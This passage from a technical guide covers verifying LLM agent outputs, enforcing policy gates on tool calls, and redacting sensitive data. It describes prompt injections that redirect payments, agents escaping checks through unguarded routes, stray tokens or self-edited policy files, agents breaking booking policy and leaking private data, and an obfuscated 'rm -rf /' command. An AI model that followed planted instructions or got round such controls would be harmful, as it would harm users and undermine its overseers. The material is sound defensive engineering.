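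As of mid-2026, a strong model with tools and time to check its work seems to get between 5% and 15% of values wrong or missing on business documents. Labs have released stronger models since, so that share is probably smaller now. A developer can learn little about one particular tool from an average over many documents. Domain checks have to catch the outputs that are valid but wrong, and *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends reporting their share separately.

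### Checking an answer against its sources

An informational answer has no order number to look up, but a program can test its claims against documents. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Split the answer into separate claims, such as "you can apply for the reduced fare after you travel".
2. Find the passages in trusted documents that bear on each claim.
3. Decide whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it.
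4. Remove or correct unsupported claims, or send the answer to a person.

Simple text matching can partly check whether an output is correct. Before adding an example to their training data, Ahn and colleagues checked that each value appeared in the source table, after removing punctuation and spaces so that "$1,000" matched "1000". This takes little compute and catches many invented values, but it accepts a real number from the wrong row and rejects a correct paraphrase.

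A model can judge meaning as well as wording, but its accuracy depends heavily on which text it is given. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the arguments of tool calls. One experiment used a list containing the correct value and seven wrong ones. Four judge models were given only the first 1,000 characters of the list, which always included one of the wrong values but only sometimes included the correct one.

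The researchers measured how often a judge scored a correct value above an incorrect one, where 50% is no better than chance. When the four judges could see the correct entry, they scored between 91.9% and 99.9%. When it was cut off, they scored between 39.8% and 49.0%, so they tended to prefer the wrong value, which they could still see, to the correct one. Three of the judges were also tested with the full text, and all three scored above 98%.

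In another test, the researchers searched the history for passages that contained the proposed value and gave those to the judges. When the value was wrong, the search found passages that contained the wrong value, and three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values. The largest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only two.

The best-performing method had a separate model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write down what the value should be. With that reference, all four judges scored above 98% on the test with the hidden entry. For an informational answer, the equivalent is to search the documents using the customer's question instead of the chatbot's reply. In the Air Canada case, that would have meant searching for the bereavement policy.

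These experiments used single values and judges of up to 27 billion parameters. Prose is harder to check, because a claim may combine several passages or leave out an important exception. Developers should test the check on their own answers and documents before relying on it.

Showing people where a claim came from also helps, though models are still imprecise at this. In *ExtractBench*, the best system scored 84.9% for giving a correct value with the right page, but only 46.4% for also marking the right words. The general-purpose models scored zero because they don't return locations by default. For now, linking to the page is more realistic than highlighting the exact phrase.

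#### When an answer deserves this check

A chatbot's answer is worth checking when someone is likely to act on it and a mistake would do serious harm. Medical, legal and financial answers often meet both conditions. A patient may take the dose in the answer, a tenant may miss a deadline to appeal, and a customer may buy a ticket because of a promised refund. On the working scale these answers are at least level 2, and a wrong dose could cause permanent harm. Checking every sentence a chatbot writes would be slow, and it is pointless for a summary that sits next to the original.

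The most important claims to check in such an answer are amounts, dates, doses, eligibility rules and exceptions. The documents need to be accurate too, because the check only compares the answer with them. If the fare page is out of date, the check will approve an out-of-date answer.

### Asking the user instead of repairing the output

When a check finds a problem, the program can try to repair the output or ask the user. Repair is fine when only one result is possible. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), for example, describes a component that checks tool calls before they run and automatically converts formats such as dates and currencies. A program can safely turn "March 5, 2026" into "2026-03-05", but it would have to guess at "03/05/2026", which means March 5 in the United States and May 3 in most of Europe.

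Guessing is much more dangerous in a safety-critical field, such as an allergy, a medicine dose or the recipient of a payment. In the fries order, the program finds a conflict between "no dairy" and "cheese sauce" and returns the order to the model to fix. The model can pass the check by deleting either the cheese sauce or the allergy, but only the customer knows which was the mistake. Li therefore recommends stopping the order and asking for clarification when a safety-critical field fails.

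Models often invent a value when a required field has no option for missing information. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes but no text from any of the replies, and asked how people were reacting. When answering in ordinary prose, GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in one of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a sentiment field with no "unknown" option, it made one up in all 40. When the schema included "insufficient evidence" as a value, it never made one up.

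This fallback doesn't work for every model. All nine open models that Usman tested still invented answers at least 60% of the time even when they could use it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Yet Sonnet never invented a customer's complaint in a second test, which used support tickets for calls that had no transcript, so a developer has to test the exact fields that matter.

Developers also can't count on an agent to ask for information it lacks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on office tasks with missing information and had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

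*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that meant the agent should refuse or ask. The models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the others. They weren't noticeably more careful when the task would change something, holding back correctly in 58.5% of those cases compared with 61.8% when the task was only to report. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

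Ordinary code should therefore trigger the question, regardless of the model's confidence. If the order has two mugs and the customer wrote "refund the mug", the program can detect that two items match, hold the refund and ask which one the customer meant.

Asking has a cost as well, since customers get annoyed by questions the shop could answer itself. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, treat this as a choice between asking the user, searching for information, acting reversibly and committing to something irreversible. They score each option as:

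value = *P*(success) − *λ* × (cost of the interaction) − *η* × *P*(critical error)

Here a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorization, and *λ* and *η* are the weights on the cost and the error. A larger *η* favors asking when the agent might otherwise make a critical error. The researchers trained a small model to estimate these quantities and choose an option, which improved a test agent's overall score by up to 0.0575. The gain is modest and the estimates aren't calibrated probabilities, so the formula is more useful for thinking about the choice than for making it automatically.

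A simpler rule is to look up whatever is in the shop's records and ask the user about whatever only they know. For a level 1 action, the agent can usually go ahead with its best guess and tell the user what it assumed, since the user can undo it. For levels 2 and 3, the program should hold the action until the user answers, even if that means a refund is never paid. The question should name the choices, such as "Do you want the $12 mug or the $30 mug refunded?", because people are likely to click yes to a vague "Is this correct?" Once the user answers, the program should rerun the domain checks on the new payload, since the model may have changed other fields when it added the answer.

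## Applying policy before an action runs

An action can be correct and still not be permitted. The kettle on order 1182 may have cost $40 and arrived broken, but the shop may forbid customers from issuing their own refunds, or may want a manager to review larger ones. A *policy* is a set of explicit rules about which actions a program may run, must refuse or must send for approval, and for whom. Unlike a domain check, a policy check compares the payload with what the person behind the request is authorized to do.

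### Why the rules can't just go in the prompt

Developers often write policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Enforcement then depends on the model, which may be reading text that an attacker planted. A program outside the model applies the same rules whatever the model writes.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested an agent that handled bookings for a simulated airline. The agent ran on the small open model Gemma 4 26B and had the airline's policy in its prompt. Of the 353 changes it made, 234 (66.3%) broke a rule that the researchers could check automatically. Most often, the agent made a change without first getting the customer's confirmation. When a program outside the model enforced the rules, 3 of 116 changes (2.6%) broke one.

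The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the policy, in which every change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes, it drops to 36.8%. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than Gemma, at 86.9% on the strict reading. Neither is a frontier model, so stronger models would probably break fewer rules.

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on four models six explicit rules for handling data. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 57.6% without enforcement and 0.2% with it. Part of this gap doesn't reflect disobedience, because a prompt can't stop a tool from returning a secret.

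### From a proposed call to a decision

An enforced policy check goes roughly like this:

1. **Intercept the call.** The program holds the pending action before it reaches the tool.
2. **Put it in a standard form.** Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, convert clicks, API calls and tool calls into one kind of record. It lists the session, the agent, the channel, the type of action, the target, the payload, where the data came from, any other context and the time. One rule about sending email can then cover both an agent that clicks "Send" and one that calls the mail service directly.
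3. **Gather context.** The program looks up the user's role, the resource and what has happened in the session.
4. **Evaluate the rules.** Ordinary code compares the record with each rule.
5. **Return a decision.** The program allows the call, refuses it or asks someone.

Step 3 is reliable only if its facts come from trustworthy sources. Yu and colleagues' gate takes facts from tool results and the user's messages, but never from the agent's claims. If a planted email tricks the agent into treating a transfer as approved by the user, the gate still has no record of that approval. *AgentCap* (2026) also separates trusted from untrusted material within tool results. The policy's author marks the user's instruction and certain fields as trusted, and free text as untrusted. This allows a payment the user requested but blocks a recipient planted in a document.

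Designers have to choose how much the program tells the agent after a refusal. Yu and colleagues have the program return the rule and the policy sentence behind it so that the agent can try something else. Millstone and colleagues have it return only a generic failure, because an explanation could help an attacker work out the policy. The explanation is probably worth that risk when the rule is a shop's own refund limit.

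### A small refund policy

Suppose the shop's agent works for both support staff and customers. Its refund policy could look like this:

```
rule 1: ALLOW issue_refund
        if user.role = "support" and amount <= 50

rule 2: ASK a manager about issue_refund
        if user.role = "support" and amount > 50 and amount <= 100

rule 3: REFUSE issue_refund
        if refunded_today(customer) + amount > 100

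if several rules match: REFUSE beats ASK, and ASK beats ALLOW
if no rule matches: REFUSE
```

The role comes from the login session, and the total in rule 3 comes from the payment records. Here are three requests for customers who have had no other refunds that day:

| Request | Matching rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A support employee's agent proposes $40 for the kettle | Rule 1 | Allow |
| A support employee's agent proposes $90 for a coffee machine | Rule 2 | Ask a manager |
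| A customer's agent proposes $40 for the kettle | None | Refuse |

The first and third payloads can be identical. Only the context differs, so a check that reads the payload alone can't tell them apart.

#### When rules conflict

Suppose the coffee machine's buyer has already received $40 in refunds that day. The $90 refund would bring the total to $130, so it matches both rule 2 and rule 3. The policy refuses it because a refusal takes precedence over a request for approval.

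Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), each rule specifies who it applies to, which action on which resource it permits or forbids, and any conditions, written with "when" and "unless". A validator checks the rules against a schema of the application's users, actions and resources. Cedar denies a request if any forbid rule matches it, and *RAISE* (2026) notes that it also denies a request if no permit rule applies. The order of the rules doesn't matter, so moving a rule within the file can't change a decision.

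A policy's default, which decides what happens to an action that no rule covers, matters as much as its rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for AI agents that checks its forbid rules first and blocks anything that no rule covers. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system, built mainly for coding agents, that applies the most severe matching rule but allows anything that no rule covers, unless the developer changes the setting. Allowing by default makes some sense for an agent that runs hundreds of harmless commands, but it also lets through any harmful command nobody wrote a rule for.

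Conflicts can also arise when a company, a developer and a user each have rules for the same agent. Progent applies the highest-priority policy first and consults the next one only if the first does not cover the call. A broad "allow" at the top therefore stands even if a lower policy would have blocked the call. Millstone and colleagues let only the owner of the data grant access, and an agent's own policy can only take access away. Their approach is safer when the top-level rules are broad.

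Missing information can also produce the wrong decision. If the payment records are offline, `refunded_today` has no value, so rule 3 may fail to match and the shop then pays the refund under rule 1. Yu and colleagues write important conditions as requirements, so that a missing fact blocks the call. The shop could move the daily-total condition into rules 1 and 2, or refuse every refund when the lookup fails.

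#### Policy languages in commercial products

Developers can write such rules in ordinary code, but a dedicated language makes them easier to read and analyze. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) lists Cedar, Rego, XACML and NGAC among the languages in use. *AutoCedar* cites Amazon's explanation of why it chose Cedar for Bedrock AgentCore, its commercial platform for agents. Millstone and colleagues use Cedar in a simplified prototype of their system. They tested only this prototype, but Redpanda, the data company where they work, runs a fuller version in production.

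### AgentTrust and OpenAgentFlow

AgentTrust sits between an agent and its tools. It records each action's type, tool, description, parameters, raw text, session and time, then assigns the action one of five risk levels, from none to critical. It also gives one of four verdicts. "Allow" and "warn" let the action run, "block" stops it, and "review" sends it to a person or a second policy. If the checker crashes, the verdict is "review".

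AgentTrust has 170 rules for dangers such as deleting system files or reading stored passwords. Before applying them, it undoes common ways of disguising a command. The shell command `r=rm; $r -rf /` deletes everything on a computer without containing the text "rm -rf", so AgentTrust first replaces `$r` with its value.

On 300 labelled scenarios, AgentTrust gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time. It let through 5.4% of the actions it should have blocked, compared with 88.4% for a simple list of 50 forbidden patterns, and it flagged 2.3% of the harmless actions. On a second set of 630 scenarios, AgentTrust let through 6.4% of the actions it should have blocked, or 15.7% without the step that undoes disguises.

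These figures are probably optimistic, because Yang wrote the rules, labelled the first set and added rules for scenarios in the second set that the software had missed. AgentTrust also has a tracker for attacks that take several steps, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it out. Turning the tracker off didn't change the results, but every scenario was a single action, so the test couldn't show whether the tracker works.

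#### Following data through a session

OpenAgentFlow is designed to address harm that spans several steps. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts some of it in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, and the sales agent may not know where the numbers came from.

OpenAgentFlow tracks data from its source to its destination. When a tool returns a phone number from the user's contacts, the code around the tool records the number and its source. If the same number later appears in an email, even with different spacing, a rule can block the email. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard is less precise because it doesn't check whether the outgoing data is the data the agent read.

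Chen and colleagues tested the system on 300 cases of their own. It blocked 95.35% of the 172 harmful actions and 7.81% of the 128 harmless ones. The errors came mostly from disguised values that the matching missed and harmless numbers that looked like private ones. With only explicit rules and data tracking, and no model to judge unclear cases, the system still blocked 94.19% of the harmful actions.

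Session history seems to matter more than the choice of policy language. When the researchers gave AgentSpec, another rule system, the same history, its accuracy was 93.00%, compared with 94.00% for OpenAgentFlow. VeriSafe, a checker that saw only the current action, blocked 37.79% of harmful actions.

On 1,220 cases from AgentDojo, OpenAgentFlow caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and wrongly stopped 1.96% of safe ones. About 41% of those cases went to a model for the final decision, so these figures measure the rules and the model together. The system did less well on a simulated Android phone, where it blocked 82.5% of attacks over 98 runs.

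### What enforcement does to attacks and to ordinary work

Progent's rules can change with every task. If a user asks an agent to send them a summary of their email on Slack, a model writes a policy that lets the agent read recent emails and send Slack messages only to that user. A planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger then fails, because no rule allows the agent to send email.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses fixed rules with three main parts: a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The researchers also tested rules for a household robot, such as one that stops it from pouring water onto a laptop.

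The table shows how often harm occurred and how often the agent completed its tasks, with and without enforcement. Each row measures harm differently, so the rows aren't a ranking.

| Test | Measure of harm | Harm, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeed | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| AgentSpec on a household robot | Hazardous tasks carried out, by category | 0–79% → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
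| Yu and colleagues, airline | Changes that break policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, online shop | Changes that break policy | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, AgentDojo banking | Attacks that succeed | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Millstone and colleagues | Trials with a leak or forbidden change | 57.6% → 0.2% | 79.1% → 60.9% |

Progent's completion figures come from Yu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version. The AgentSpec and banking completion rates cover harmless tasks with no attack.

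Harm falls sharply in every row, but the effect on ordinary work varies. The airline agent completed more tasks with the gate, apparently because forbidden changes usually left the booking in the wrong state, so the task failed anyway. The gain on the first attempt could be due to chance, but the gain in completing a task two, three or four times in a row was statistically significant. The agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate, which explains some of the reduction in harm.

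Millstone and colleagues found that enforcement lowered task completion by 18 points, but this measure counts a task as complete even if the agent leaked a secret. When they counted only work that was both useful and safe, enforcement raised completion by 21.8 points.

#### When the honest task looks like the attack

Applying policy before an action runs has the greatest drawbacks when an agent has to act on something it has just read. One AgentDojo user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number appears only in that file, and an account number planted by an attacker would reach the agent in the same way.

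Yu and colleagues ran their own gate and Progent on the banking tasks, with Gemma as the model. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to 5.6%. Twelve of the 16 remaining successes came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't name the recipient. Progent wrote its policy from the user's request, so it had no account number to restrict the payment to. Yu and colleagues' gate allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. It stopped every payment to the attacker, but it also blocked payment of the real bill.

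A rule based on where the recipient's name came from can't distinguish a real bill from a fake one. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, tightening a rule of this kind cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. At least for payments, showing the user the account number and asking them to confirm it is probably better than letting attacks through or blocking harmless tasks.

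### Making sure the decision holds

A policy works only if the agent can't get around it. The developer has to make sure that every route to the action goes through the check, that the model can't edit the rules, and that the program executes exactly the payload that someone approved.

#### Every route passes the check

An agent may be able to take an action through a route that nobody checks, as in the PocketOS case. Progent can leave such a route open when users run it as a proxy, a program that relays an agent's calls. The proxy doesn't require changes to the agent's code, but it can't intercept calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools too by adding Progent to the agent's code.

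Hiding a dangerous tool from the model's list isn't enough if the tool still accepts calls. Millstone and colleagues use a stronger design, which keeps the password or access token inside the checking program so the agent has nothing to log in with. In *AgentCap*, the policy engine issues a token for an approved call, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. Developers also have to remove stray credentials, like the token that the PocketOS agent found.

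#### The model can't edit the rules

An agent that can write to its own policy file can give itself permission. So can an agent that can choose its identity, because it could claim to be an agent with looser rules. Millstone and colleagues therefore have the platform attach the agent's identity outside the arguments that the model writes.

Progent lets a model propose new rules during a task, because the agent may not learn that it needs another tool until it reads an email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result could lead the model to loosen the policy.

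The current version of Progent checks each proposal with a solver, a program that can prove whether any input satisfies a set of logical conditions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the old policy allows and *A*(*P*′) the set that the new one allows. Progent applies the change automatically only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A policy change needs approval if the new policy would allow any call that the old one refused. Limiting Slack messages to one recipient doesn't need approval, but adding permission to send email does. Only 6% of changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

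The solver can't determine whether expanding the policy is wise, so the protection depends on the approver. In Shi and colleagues' main test, the approver accepted everything, and 1.0% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

#### The approved payload is the one that runs

Suppose a manager approves a $90 refund for a coffee machine. If the program records only that "the refund" was approved, the agent could change the amount or the recipient before the payment is sent.

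The usual way to catch changes to a call after approval is a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the whole payload. Any change to the payload produces a different digest. The program stores the digest with the approval, computes it again just before execution, and refuses the call if the two don't match. Redpanda's production system ties each approval to the digest, the approver and the policy version, then runs the stored call instead of letting the agent write it again.

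The stored call has to include everything that affects the result. Millstone and colleagues' public prototype saves a held request's address and body but not its query parameters and headers, which can also change what the request does. The prototype never runs a held request, so the omission does no damage there, and their tests don't show how well approval works in practice. The omission would matter in a system that runs held requests.

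An approval should also work only once. In Yu and colleagues' gate, each confirmation covers one attempt, and a failed call needs a new confirmation before the agent can retry. Otherwise, an agent that retries after a network error could pay the same refund twice. As a result, the user has to confirm more often. On the airline tasks, the confirmation rule accounted for 61% of the gate's 226 refusals.

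### Objections to rules

#### Rules miss cases nobody foresaw

In the tests, some violations got through because rules were missing or too broad. Of the 40 violations that got past Yu and colleagues' gate in the online shop, 21 broke two parts of the policy that nobody had turned into rules. In the banking tests with Llama, the agent followed planted instructions in 11 of 140 cases by sending money to people the user had paid before. The rule allowed these payments because it treated every known recipient as safe. They came to $41,250, including $40,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question. A limit on the amount would probably have stopped the largest payments.

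Adding rules helps up to a point. On its 300 scenarios, AgentTrust's accuracy rose from 44.3% with 22 rules to 94.0% with 68. It was 97.7% with 86 rules and 97.0% with 170, including four written for the test. Yang improved the software at the same time, so the rules don't explain the whole gain.

The best way to handle actions that nobody foresaw is to refuse by default. Gaps in the rules then cause false blocks, which users will notice and report, instead of misses. This works well for a shop agent with a dozen tools but badly for a coding agent that can type any command. Developers can instead have a model judge whatever the rules don't block. In AgentTrust, this cut misses from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised false blocks from 2.3% to 9.0%.

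#### Writing rules is laborious

The work of writing and maintaining a policy depends on what its rules describe. Yu and colleagues covered nine kinds of banking attack with three rules, because checking whether the user had named the recipient was enough for seven of them. They wrote the policy for a published set of attacks, so it may work less well against new ones. But a rule about recipients doesn't need an update each time an attacker finds new wording.

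Models can do much of the work of drafting rules. Yu and colleagues had Gemma turn the airline's written policy into ten rules, and agents under those rules completed at least as many tasks as agents under 16 handwritten ones. A frontier model did the same job for $1.02, with similar results. People still had to define the conditions that the rules could use, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and write code to test each of the 34 conditions across three kinds of business.

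#### Rules drafted by a model need checking

When Yu and colleagues skipped their checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules couldn't work at all. For example, the shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The frontier model made some of the same kinds of mistake, so a better model doesn't remove the need for checks.

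Ordinary code can find most of these errors. It can test whether a rule's tools exist, whether they take the arguments the rule uses, and whether the rule's condition can ever be true. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses similar automatic checks on Cedar policies and sends the errors back to the model to fix.

Errors of meaning are harder to find. A phone company's policy said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model wrote a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. In tasks the agent had completed successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

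Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to write AgentSpec rules. The rules for the household robot rarely triggered wrongly (95.56% precision) but caught only 70.96% of the hazards. Newer models would probably do better, but *Structured Decomposition* concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting the written policy, not writing the code.

Passing a few tests isn't strong evidence that a policy is correct. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system whose developers deliberately put errors into correct policies. The system's five tests caught only 9.2% of those errors. The paper's own method limits what the model can get wrong by having it fill in a fixed template, which ordinary code then turns into a policy.

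Handwritten rules need the same scrutiny. The airline's policy bans changes to basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades. Gemma's rule blocked the upgrades too, and so did the rule the researchers had written by hand to check it. They found the mistake only when they had another model review the refusals and then compared its objections with the policy.

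## Removing sensitive fragments and active content

A permitted output can still contain something the shop shouldn't pass on. A reply to a customer might include someone else's phone number, or code that the customer's browser will run. *Redaction* removes or replaces information the recipient shouldn't learn, such as the phone number. *Encoding* rewrites the code so that the browser displays it instead of running it.

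### Three ways to find sensitive text

Suppose the shop's agent writes this delivery note: "Priya Nolan (12 Mill Lane, card 4111 1111 1111 1111) wants the kettle on Friday, after her chemotherapy." Three kinds of detector, applied in turn, would ideally change it like this:

| Detector | Note afterwards |
|---|---|
| Patterns and checksums | Priya Nolan (12 Mill Lane, card [CARD]) wants the kettle on Friday, after her chemotherapy. |
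| Trained recognizer | [NAME] ([ADDRESS], card [CARD]) wants the kettle on Friday, after her chemotherapy. |
| Language model | [NAME] ([ADDRESS], card [CARD]) wants the kettle on Friday, after [HEALTH]. |

#### Patterns and checksums

A pattern describes what a fragment looks like, such as 16 digits with optional spaces. Many harmless numbers fit that description, so the program also computes a checksum, which for card numbers is the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. Here the total is 30, so the number passes, but so would about one in ten random numbers.

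*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector built at Cisco that relies on the surrounding words and leaves checksums to a later step. In the sentence "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", the digits pass the checksum for card numbers, but a detector should leave them alone. A real card number can also fail the checksum if the customer mistypes a digit.

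Passwords and access keys are easier to find when the company that issues them uses a distinctive format. *SecretSifter* (2026) describes a scanner with 134 rules for such formats, and another 52 that apply only if a word associated with the company appears nearby. The scanner also measures how random a string looks, using Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is each distinct character's share of the string, and the default threshold is 3.5. A 20-character key with no repeated characters scores 4.3. The password `kettle2024` scores 2.7, so this test would miss it.

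*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) tested nine scanners on web code that contained 194 real credentials. The best static scanner, which reads code without running it, found 36.6% of them. The best scanner designed for live applications found 77.8%. All nine missed the same 27 credentials (13.9%). The code came from one organization and Gorijala acknowledges a developer's conflict of interest, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

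#### Trained recognizers

Names and addresses have no checksum, but they can be found with a trained recognizer, a model that has learned from labeled examples to mark which words belong to a name, an address or another category. OpenAI (2026) released one called Privacy Filter, which sorts text into eight categories, including names, addresses and secrets. It labels the whole text in one pass instead of writing an answer, and it is small enough to run on a laptop.

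Hsu and Berlin's recognizer is smaller still and takes about 20 milliseconds per input on a workstation graphics card. That is fast enough for a developer to run it on every output and send only the suspicious ones to a slower detector.

#### Language models

A recognizer trained on names and numbers won't usually flag "chemotherapy". A language model can follow a written instruction such as "remove anything about the customer's health", but this requires another model call and sends the sensitive text to one more system.

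Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the guide to a commercial product that checks traffic to and from models, describes a checking model that returns the entire text with the sensitive parts replaced. A model that rewrites the whole text could also change an amount or drop a "not", so it is safer to have the model list the sensitive fragments and let ordinary code remove them.

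### How much the detectors miss

A detector's *recall* is the share of sensitive fragments it finds, and its *precision* is the share of its alarms that are right. A detector with low recall misses many of the fragments, and when precision is low, many of the alarms are false.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. The overall score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Highly sensitive items include health, religion, criminal records and dates of birth.

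| Detector | Kind | Overall score | Recall on highly sensitive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns plus a name recognizer | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER | Trained recognizer | 0.320 | 42% |
| Privacy Filter | Trained recognizer | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model | 0.636 | 77% |

Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, also found only 2% of partial items, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while Claude found 84%. Newer language models would probably do better than the two in the table. But the records are synthetic, and Vats and colleagues caution that invented text may state details such as religion more plainly than real text does.

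A detector can miss card numbers even when it has a rule for them. In *PIIBench* (2026), which combines several English datasets, Presidio found none of 23 card numbers, possibly because invented numbers often fail the checksum.

#### Results depend on the test

OpenAI reports 94% precision and 98% recall for Privacy Filter on its main benchmark. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 benchmarks and found precision between 31% and 54% and recall between 70% and 85% on most of the other sets of personal data. On English financial text, the filter missed about half of the sensitive fragments.

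Part of the gap comes from the scoring. OpenAI counted individual tokens, while Uppala required the exact start and end of each fragment. The medical and legal test sets also label only information about the person asking the question, so the filter lost points for flagging information about anyone else. After OpenAI trained the filter on 10% of that data, its token-level F1 score rose from 0.545 to 0.962. A developer with even a few hundred labeled examples should probably try training the filter on them.

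Hsu and Berlin show how much a detector's measured recall depends on what counts as a social security number. On one dataset, their detector's recall was 92.3% by their own labels and 23.7% by the dataset's original labels, for the same output. Many of the disputed items were strings formatted like an identity number, in sentences that didn't indicate what they were. Two other models agreed with the new labels on 68% and 72% of the disputed items they reviewed. An organization that wants to hide every such string should use the 23.7% figure.

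#### Unusual formats and other languages

OpenAI also tested Privacy Filter on invented English examples with different wording and formatting:

| How the fragment appears | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| After a clue ("My phone number is ...") | 95% | 86% |
| Before a clue ("... is my phone number") | 87% | 71% |
| With no clue | 82% | 58% |
| With odd spacing | 70% | 63% |
| With digits written as words | 72% | 67% |
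| In a phonetic alphabet ("charlie oscar") | 27% | 69% |
| With "[at]" or "[dot]" in an address | 56% | 98% |

Results also vary by language. On card, social security and tax numbers, Hsu and Berlin's detector had 100% recall in English but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. Uppala found that Privacy Filter's score on personal names fell from 0.40 in English to 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. OpenAI's own tests were far more favorable, with 86% recall in Arabic and 89% in Russian. Uppala's names came from news and encyclopedic text, so many probably belong to public figures, whom the filter is supposed to leave alone. That could lower the scores, but it doesn't explain why English did so much better than Ukrainian.

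Combining detection methods helps find sensitive fragments. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) tested a hybrid detector in 13 countries and regions. The detector had a recall of 60.5%, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o and 36.2% for trained recognizers, but it still missed about two in five sensitive fragments.

#### Rare fragments and false alarms

Hsu and Berlin set their detector to wrongly flag each category in at most 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. At that setting, it found 97.6% of the card numbers in one dataset. If the shop sends 100,000 messages and ten contain a card number, the detector would probably find all ten but could also flag about 100 harmless messages. Only about one flagged message in 11 would then contain a card number. Replacing order numbers with "[CARD]" in the harmless messages would be a nuisance, but blocking those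 messages could be much worse.

### The right fragment for the wrong recipient

The fully redacted delivery note is useless to a courier, who needs Priya Nolan's name and address. The payment service needs the card number, and neither needs the information about chemotherapy. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a postal address is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not for a product-support request.

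Privacy researchers use the term *contextual integrity* for the idea that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the context. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five factors: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and under what conditions it is shared. A detector that reads only the text can usually identify the type of information but not the other four factors.

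Agents often share protected information that a task doesn't require. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks that they could complete without sharing any. In one, an agent asked to update a hiring manager about a candidate also passed on the candidate's background check. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work.

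The agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details. Redaction is unlikely to catch the preferences, because they have no fixed format and look harmless out of context. Inspecting only the messages that leave the company isn't enough either, because agents in *CI-Work* (2026) generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues. They also leaked more to people above the user in the hierarchy than to people below.

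#### Leaks inside tool calls

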